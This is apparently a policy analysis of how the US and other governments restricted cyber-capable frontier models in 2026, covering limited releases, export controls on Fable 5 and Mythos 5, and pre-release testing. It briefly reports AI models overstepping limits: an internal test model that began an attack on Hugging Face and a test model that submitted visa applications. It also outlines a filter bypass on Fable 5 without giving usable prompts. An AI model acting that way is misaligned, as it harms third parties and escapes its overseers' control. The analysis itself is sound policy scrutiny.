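OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June was much shorter and was the government's idea. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to limit the model at first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Techopedia adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against a public release without prior approval.

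OpenAI's preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the participants, and that OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo is the more persuasive evidence, since a chief executive has little reason to exaggerate the government's control to staff.

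The Commerce Department cleared the wider release after more tests, according to an Axios report cited by Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. OpenAI widened the preview internationally and opened the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

There seems to be no public count of what the 20 companies repaired in that time. OpenAI presented the preview largely as a test of its safeguards, including whether they interfered with legitimate work. Thirteen days can be enough for such a test but is too short for much repair, since even the serious open-source flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average.

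OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from "cyber defenders", among others. The objection has some merit, because defenders outside the group of 20 had no head start. But OpenAI accepted the limit as the quickest way to a broad release, and the delay was short.

### What Glasswing's partners fixed

An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Most partners repair their own products without announcing each fix, so outsiders cannot count all the fixes.

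Open-source projects are easier to track because Anthropic publishes counts of the flaws it has reported and the patches it knows of. Coopersmith (2026) quotes *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* as showing that, by 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, about 12% of the number of flaws reported (Anthropic, 2026). Its models had found 37,966 possible flaws, but outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them.

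VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts just 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and calls the result a "staggering failure". *Glasswing* (2026), from KIberblick, a German site that runs its own small flaw-finding service, explains why this count is lower than the 629 reported elsewhere. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 also include flaws that maintainers patched without replying to the report. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs, though a patch protects only the people who install it.

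VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and it doubts that the others are of much use to attackers. But exploitation could equally be low because defenders repaired the flaws in time, so the figure can't show whether Glasswing was necessary.

### How much a head start is worth

Suppose that partners know of 1,000 flaws and fix 10% of those that remain each week. The number left after t weeks is:

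remaining flaws = 1,000 × (1 − 0.10)ᵗ

About 656 flaws are still open after four weeks, and 282 after twelve. If attackers get a rival model with similar skill in week 4 instead of week 12, they have 374 more open flaws to look for. The first weeks reduce the number most, because each week's fixes close 10% of the flaws that remain.

Ten per cent a week is optimistic for open-source software. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, or about 23 a week. Over the same period the number of unpatched reports rose from about 1,500 to 4,500, so they were fixing somewhere between 0.5% and 1.5% of the backlog each week. Partners may also be responsible for only part of the affected software. The table compares these cases:

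| Head start | 10% a week, partners responsible for all 1,000 flaws | 10% a week, partners responsible for 600 | 1% a week, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 810 left | 886 left | 980 left |
| 4 weeks | 656 left | 794 left | 961 left |
| 12 weeks | 282 left | 569 left | 886 left |

The 1% column probably overstates the problem. Some reports are duplicates or mistakes, many were recent, and maintainers can sensibly leave minor flaws until later. Companies also repair their own code much faster. Customers of one Anthropic scanning tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Still, much open-source software would benefit more from extra people to review reports and write patches than from a longer head start.

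The time available may also be shorter than developers expect. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. On 26 June, 80 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks. This is only one benchmark, and in OpenAI's tests on two browsers GPT-5.6 Sol found parts of an attack but did not complete one by itself. Still, eleven weeks is a reasonable estimate of Glasswing's lead over a close rival. If 10% of the remaining flaws were fixed each week, 314 of the 1,000 would be left after eleven weeks.

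GPT-5.6 came with filters and account checks, so its release did not give every attacker the same tools. An open-weight model of similar skill would give attackers those tools, and neither Anthropic nor the White House could withdraw it. During the dispute over Fable 5 in June, Anthropic argued that researchers could get other models to show the behaviour that worried officials. According to Techopedia, these models included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer known for open-weight releases. This suggests that restricting one American model does little to limit skills that other models already have, though it doesn't show that Kimi matched Mythos, because Anthropic was describing routine security research.

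A government planning a limited release should assume that defenders' head start will be short and have partners begin with the flaws that could do the most damage. Developers of open-weight models could also give defenders a head start by hosting a new model on their own servers and limiting access to selected users for several weeks before publishing the weights.

### Large firms and small hospitals

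Early access also gives partners a commercial advantage. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) warns that if officials help choose partners under Executive Order 14409, the government will in effect be picking winners. The order sets no published criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner, so existing relationships could matter more than need.

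The usual defence of starting with large firms is that everyone else runs their software. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, a rural hospital benefits by updating its browser. This is a strong argument for the first few weeks, but the hospital may take months to install an update, and it also has old equipment and badly configured networks that no software company will repair. The tools that Executive Order 14409 is meant to bring to such hospitals won't help much without staff to use them.

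Partners may also learn of dangers that others need to know about. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that contracts should not stop any organisation from "warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed Glasswing's disclosure policy amid this pressure. Any limited release should allow such warnings from the start, because outsiders can't protect themselves from a flaw that only the partners know about.

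Overload is now a bigger problem for open-source maintainers than exclusion. Some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports by November, 3,225 of them without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool used by a vast number of devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. Since 26 October, curl's maintainers have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of what they call an "avalanche". Attackers can therefore read about those flaws before anyone fixes them.

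Anthropic's new fund for open-source security offers $35 million in credits, which can pay for a model to draft patches. A person still has to decide whether each patch is safe to use, and Executive Order 14409 may help more with this. It creates a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies would check reported flaws and decide which patches come first (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). If it works, open-source volunteers would get fewer reports, with the most urgent ones first.

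### Publishing the criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes that the standards institute NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after public comment, at a cost of about $2.5 million. An applicant would have to:

- name a specific job in protecting critical infrastructure that needs early access
- have enough security to protect that access
- offer a public benefit that matches the commercial advantage it gains
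- log its use of the model and accept responsibility for it

Applicants could be customers of the developer, but they could not be chosen for that reason. The other criteria are reasonable, except that the third would be hard to apply because nobody can reliably quantify either side.

The memo also cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative as a precedent. The US cybersecurity agency CISA set up this partnership with industry in 2021 without clear criteria for joining. Its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisers later told it to explain how others could take part.

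The government could publish its criteria for trusted partners while keeping its hacking benchmark secret. Officials might object that published criteria would help a spy write a convincing application. Anthropic's programme is good evidence against this, because the company lists the documents it wants and then checks them against registries and other independent sources. Drug and vehicle regulators also publish what they require, as Tech Policy Press points out in its criticism of the order.

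### Leaks and internal models

Every extra partner adds risk. If each of Glasswing's roughly 200 organisations filled the 25 places that Specialized Access allows, about 5,000 people could use the model with few filters. According to Claw Times, *The Verge* judged that Anthropic had "bungled" the secure release of Mythos. A stolen account is much easier to deal with than stolen weights because the developer can close the account and read its logs, but the thief may already have a working attack by then. Small user limits and short-lived keys are therefore worth the inconvenience, particularly in the top tier.

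A company can avoid leaks through partners by keeping a model for internal use only. This also prevents misuse by customers, but the model can still cause harm. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in an internal test. Defenders outside the company get no help from such a model, while the company's staff can use abilities that nobody else has. Outsiders can also learn little about how the company uses the model, beyond the confidential risk summaries that California requires.

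A company that won't let outsiders use a model can still report the software flaws the model finds. Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw to the system's maintainers, who patched it before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

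## Can a government decide which countries and people may use a model?

In a limited release, the developer usually chooses the users, even when officials have a say. On 12 June 2026, however, the US government used export control law, which limits the supply of technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, to bar every foreign national from using two of Anthropic's models. It withdrew the order 18 days later, a week after a customer sued.

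### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The simplest kind of export is sending a controlled item out of the country, such as shipping a restricted chip to Singapore or emailing the chip's design there.

An export can also happen inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that if a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals. The rule therefore covers an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa but not one with a green card.

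BIS can require a licence by adding an item to its public control list, which exporters check to see whether they need a licence for a given country. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it issued a public rule.

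The letters also need less agreement within the government. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they don't have to approve a letter, as BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). Getting a licence can therefore take longer than it took BIS to require one.

### Weights, answers and access

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that an export rule for AI might cover. The law fits them unequally well:

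| Possible export | Who receives it | How well the law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anyone who gets a copy, and staff who work with them directly | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| The model's answers | Every user | Arguably, if an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as attack software |
| Use of the model over the internet | Every user | Poorly, because the user never receives the weights or the source code |

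An earlier regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, covered model weights. Commerce issued it in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. The rule created a control-list category for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but did not cover open-weight models. It also capped exports of AI chips to many countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". As a result, the control list had no category for a model that officials wanted to restrict a year later.

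The rule would not have helped much anyway, since foreign customers of a closed model never receive the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use, and this suggests that BIS does not already have that power.

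The best argument for Commerce's reading is that a foreign laboratory gradually acquires a model's technology by training its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign companies such as DeepSeek do this. Harvard Law Review replies that the same is true of ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. Distillation may well be a bigger threat than reverse engineering, which is a good reason to change the law, but there is little support for Commerce's reading in the existing text.

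### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's filters, and officials learned of their report.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

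The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that this could have shut out some of the researchers best able to fix the problem.

The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that people open an account with an email address and can hide their location with a commercial VPN. Business customers had a similar problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that their software may send requests to a model automatically for foreign employees who never log in to it.

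Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking skills gave officials a factual basis for worrying about those services, but says that using these grounds to cover every foreigner is unprecedented. It is hard to see how a risk from Russian intelligence justifies requiring a licence for ordinary Canadian users.

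### What the two sides said

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's account. He said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and used export controls as a last resort when it refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Officials had told Anthropic before the release that it would be the first test of Executive Order 14409, so they expected a quick response.

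A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call was a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, with no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known.

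Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement had not mentioned this. But every other model Anthropic tried on the same task could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find the same flaws.

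If those comparisons are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic also says that CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. However, Anthropic chose the tests and is the one describing CAISI's opinion, and neither Amazon nor the government has published the report behind the order. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. He named CAISI as the part of Commerce that does such assessments, which is hard to reconcile with the opinion Anthropic attributes to it.

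The government also treated OpenAI, a rival, differently. On 22 June, while Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that OpenAI was at the same time expanding its partnerships, without export controls, in countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan.

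This added to suspicions that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. In the separate lawsuit over that label, the judge described the government's evidence as "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)). But officials were worried about broken filters on a public product, which a benchmark score doesn't measure, and that could explain the different treatment without a grudge. Commerce could have dispelled much of the suspicion by publishing the standard it applied.

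### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed blocked until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. The public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

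Lutnick's letter, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, says that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for current and future models. Anthropic's own list is more specific:

- Government testers get early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards.
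- Anthropic notifies officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards and shares the fixes for testing.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. However, the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

The dispute showed that there was no agreed way to tell a trivial bypass from a dangerous one. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Officials could use it to decide when to step in, provided someone other than the developer does the scoring.

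Some restrictions outlasted the order. On 30 June Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5, but it restored access only for a set of US organisations. It said it was still coordinating with the government over its foreign partners. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the process in Executive Order 14409.

### The case for acting first

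Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues persuasively for the government's side. If officials have good reason to think that a bypass gives foreign attackers dangerous abilities, they should stop access first and settle the technical details later. Anthropic can restore a suspended service within a day, but nobody can take back a working attack once it has spread. Officials also can't describe a bypass in public without teaching people to use it.

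Officials had reason to be nervous. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its filters. Three days after launch, officials learned that someone had got past those filters, and they could not know how much the technique would let people do. The negotiations also produced a better filter in less than three weeks.

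This is a good case for a suspension of a few days, but a weaker one for a rule based on nationality, because a flaw in a filter is equally useful to an American criminal. Officials used export law because it gave them power over foreigners' access, though the problem had little to do with nationality. The letter restricted Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. An order to switch off help with hacking for all users until the filter was fixed would have fit the danger better and let hundreds of millions of people keep using the rest of the product. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set out a transparent process for doing so.

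### Britain's testers

The government can also restrict access without issuing an order. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it offered the model only to US organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American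 companies".

The security reason is somewhat persuasive. If a new model can find flaws in American government networks, the US government will want to repair them before another state's staff, even an ally's, can look for them. The accident in AISI's July test would have been another reason for caution, but the official didn't mention it. The claim that this was standing policy is harder to assess. AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before that model's launch and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra either only days before Mythos 5.1 came out or soon after, so any such policy had still allowed AISI to do some testing.

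The main problem is testing in sequence. Suppose a developer gives US agencies the model for the 30 days before its planned launch. The developer must then either give AISI the model on launch day or delay the launch by four weeks to allow AISI the EU Code's 20 business days. Most developers would choose to launch on time. The world would then lose some of its best pre-launch testing so that a much smaller US office could go first. Letting both test at once, with an agreement that AISI immediately reports any flaw in American systems to the US government, would deal with the security concern with much less harm to testing.

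The request seems to have lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed it and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, reported that neither the White House nor the companies had yet responded. AISI has since published results for Mythos 5.1 from its replays of the July attack, so it eventually got the model.

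Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). But a British law that made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering it to British customers.

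### China's draft rules

A draft from China's commerce ministry, dated 16 October 2026, would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

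Under this draft, a developer in Shanghai could sell answers from a restricted model to a bank in Lagos without a licence, but would need one to install the model in the bank's own data centre. BIS took a similar view of cloud software before June. Developers can follow such a rule without knowing anyone's nationality, and can read the list before planning a release. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

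The draft protects the technology much better than it protects potential victims, because a foreign attacker who can use a model through its website doesn't need a copy of it. The simplified licensing could matter more to other countries. A new open-weight model isn't public until its release, so Beijing might gain some control over releases that American laboratories can't match or withdraw.

### Publishing code as speech

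American courts have been wary of export rules that stop people from publishing. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this licensing scheme unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

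These rulings would most help someone who wanted to publish a model's weights. Even then, the analogy is imperfect, because nobody can learn the author's ideas by reading a trillion numbers, as they can by reading source code. A court might therefore treat weights as more like a machine than an essay.

Anthropic was selling a service and had published neither weights nor code, so its speech claim would be weaker. But Commerce's own regulations exempt software and technology that anyone can freely obtain. If letting someone use Fable 5 releases the model's technology, Anthropic had already released it to the public on 9 June. If use doesn't release it, there was no export. Commerce could answer that Anthropic's terms forbid copying the model, so nobody could obtain the technology freely. The public-release argument also doesn't apply to Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

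Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company argued that the order went beyond what Congress had authorised. It relied partly on a ban on restricting "informational materials", but that ban is in the law on economic sanctions, which Lutnick hadn't cited.

A week later, Lutnick withdrew the order that Legion wanted the court to strike down. Similarly, in 2021 the State Department asked a court to dismiss constitutional claims by Defense Distributed, a group that publishes files for 3-D-printed guns, because the department no longer regulated those files (US District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023)). When agencies drop a disputed restriction before a court rules on it,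 companies still don't know whether the next one will be lawful.

### Answering secret reasons

Anthropic had to obey the order before it had seen any written evidence. It could dispute the technical claims only because it guessed which report they were based on. The Export Control Reform Act makes this worse by exempting most decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond what the law allows, but it can't ask a judge to decide whether the order was reasonable.

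The government can give a company a fair chance to respond without revealing classified evidence. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a US Navy site in Oregon. An appeals court held in 2014 that Ralls should have been given the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Courts have been less willing to recognise a right to sell abroad than a right to keep property already bought, so Anthropic might not have won on the same argument. The Ralls standard is still sensible. Commerce could suspend a model at once, give the developer a written summary of the unclassified evidence within, say, three days, and let the order lapse after two weeks unless an official outside Commerce agreed to renew it.

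Several members of Congress objected to the method. S&P Global reports that Representative Gregory Meeks criticised sending private letters to individual companies instead of setting rules that apply to everyone. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases, but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### Allies and rival models

An order that bars all foreigners from using a model also bars defenders in allied countries. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models set back allies' cyber capabilities. The immediate harm was probably small, since partners had used Mythos 5 for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available. A long exclusion would do more damage, including to Americans. If a German manufacturer can't find the flaws in its industrial controllers, the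 American factories that use those controllers stay vulnerable too.

Determined attackers have other options. R Street points out that nothing in the June letter stopped an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer abroad. Foreign developers will also produce similar models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restrictions on valuable technology won't fully prevent its spread, and that blocking a model just before release doesn't slow development.

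Both points are right, but a temporary control can still be useful. If a model is clearly ahead of everything else, delaying hostile states' access by a few weeks gives defenders time to make repairs. This helps only if the lead is real, which the government never showed for the task in Amazon's report, and if defenders are allowed to use the time. The abandoned rule of January 2025 handled allies better, because it let companies based in 18 friendly countries receive controlled weights without applying for individual licences. A future control on access could similarly exempt AISI and foreign operators of hospitals and power grids, while still requiring a licence for countries whose intelligence services are the stated concern.

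## Should these tools be voluntary or required by law?

Under Executive Order 14409, developers choose whether to take part. But ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a different law to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Judging whether a scheme is voluntary therefore requires knowing what happens to a company that refuses, which may not be in its text.

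### The case for voluntary schemes

Governments can set up a voluntary scheme more quickly than a mandatory one. The White House finished its testing framework 60 days after Trump signed the order. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

Voluntary schemes are also easier to change. UK AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview were out of date within a month, and the institute could test again with harder tasks. A statute that specified the April tests would have needed an amendment.

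Cooperation matters most, because the best evidence is often hard to specify in a law. Developers have given AISI and CAISI unprotected models, several versions of their filters and notes on known weaknesses. A company that expects a fine will have its lawyers review every document, and its engineers will stop passing on hunches, which agencies with few experts of their own badly need.

Another argument for a voluntary scheme is that it gives officials less power to abuse, at least on paper. Officials who can forbid a release can use that power against a company they dislike, or to control what a model says.

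### The case for legal duties

A voluntary promise covers only the companies that make it, and lasts only while their managers want to keep it. Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like" access for evaluators would not bind a later chief executive of OpenAI. Government policy is no more stable. President Biden imposed a reporting requirement without a dedicated statute, and it ended on the first day of the next presidency.

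Competition also makes promises hard to keep. Suppose two developers have similar models ready. An extra month of testing is worth $200 million to each, because it avoids later repairs and lawsuits. But a developer that tests while its rival launches loses $500 million of business to that rival. The table gives one developer's gain or loss, in millions of dollars:

| | Rival tests | Rival launches at once |
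|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 200 | −300 |
| Developer launches at once | 500 | 0 |

Each developer earns $300 million more by launching at once, whatever its rival does. Both therefore launch and gain nothing, although each would gain $200 million if both tested first.

A law can change this if the expected penalty for skipping the test (the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it) is above $300 million. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million, which would be enough if the company thought it had a better than even chance of paying it. California's maximum of $1 million would be too small even if the company were certain to pay it.

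These numbers are invented. A voluntary scheme could work if customers strongly preferred tested models, and some smaller American labs fear that preference because the White House framework leaves them out. But customers can favor tested models only if they know whose models were tested and how well they did, and the American scheme publishes neither.

A law can protect companies as well as restrict them. If Congress had specified when officials may suspend a model, Anthropic could have compared the June order with the law and asked a court to enforce that standard. OpenAI and Anthropic could also have checked whether the government was treating them alike.

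Voluntary and mandatory approaches can coexist, as they do in aviation, where operators must report accidents but pilots report near misses voluntarily and with some protection from penalties. The strongest argument for voluntary schemes is that people say more when they aren't afraid, but this applies mainly to mistakes and suspicions. It is a weak reason to let a company decide whether to disclose a serious incident, such as its model breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

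### Is the American scheme voluntary?

In May 2026, the White House abandoned a draft that had a 90-day window for government access. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. The signed text is nearly identical to a leaked draft that Politico published on 22 May (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*).

A 90-day window could have used up a leading developer's whole lead. OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview on one hacking test 80 days after Anthropic announced it. A voluntary window can last only as long as companies will accept. That may be too short for an uplift trial, which needs weeks of laboratory work.

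Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their Lawfare analysis of the order "AI Governance by Phone Call". The phrase fits what happened later that month, when officials reportedly phoned OpenAI to warn it about releasing GPT-5.6 and phoned Anthropic to ask it to take down Fable 5.

A phone call from officials to a company has advantages in an emergency, but it leaves no published standard for the next company to follow and often no formal decision for a court to review. It also favors firms with good contacts, which can negotiate while others have to guess what officials want.

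The government has several ways to put pressure on a developer that declines:

- It can require export licences, as it did for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- It can stop buying from the company, or discourage others from doing so. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use.
- It can demand information under the Defense Production Act, as the Biden administration did.

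Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, came close to linking these powers to the voluntary scheme when he told Congress that the bureau had tools to use against companies that ignored the order's process.

Courts could add to the pressure. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become "de facto standards of care". If a developer skipped the review and its model then caused a disaster, the victims' lawyers would ask why the developer had refused a test that its competitors accepted.

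Foreign developers face much less of this pressure. Ropes & Gray point out that submitting a model to an American signals intelligence agency could cause a foreign company trouble in its own country. A Chinese lab that publishes its weights has little reason to take part and would lose little by staying out. Some of the developers that most worry US officials can therefore freely decline, while the scheme is close to compulsory for the American companies that already cooperate most.

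The worst feature of the present arrangement is that companies have most of the disadvantages of regulation without knowing the rules, while the public gets few of the benefits because officials can quietly choose not to use their powers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026, Trump and company leaders signed an AI accord that he has called "morally binding". He then named four officials to lead a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter on 15 October. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology, which gives it until 12 February 2027.

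Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

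The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", poor corrective action or a refusal to take responsibility. The warning sounds like a reporting duty, but it sets no deadline or penalty and doesn't define an incident. A developer with tens of thousands of odd transcripts can't tell which ones to send, and without a starting date it's unclear when a notification is "delayed". According to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan, the force's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

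The instruction may still work for a while, because no large developer wants to annoy the Director of National Intelligence. The reporting system could be useful if Michael publishes a short list of reportable events. But the force's term is about as long as the government takes to hire a good technical team. Afterwards, a permanent office will have to run the system, and it may have less influence over companies.

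### Federal bills and state laws

Members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and Congress had not passed it by early December. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and restart the committee process.

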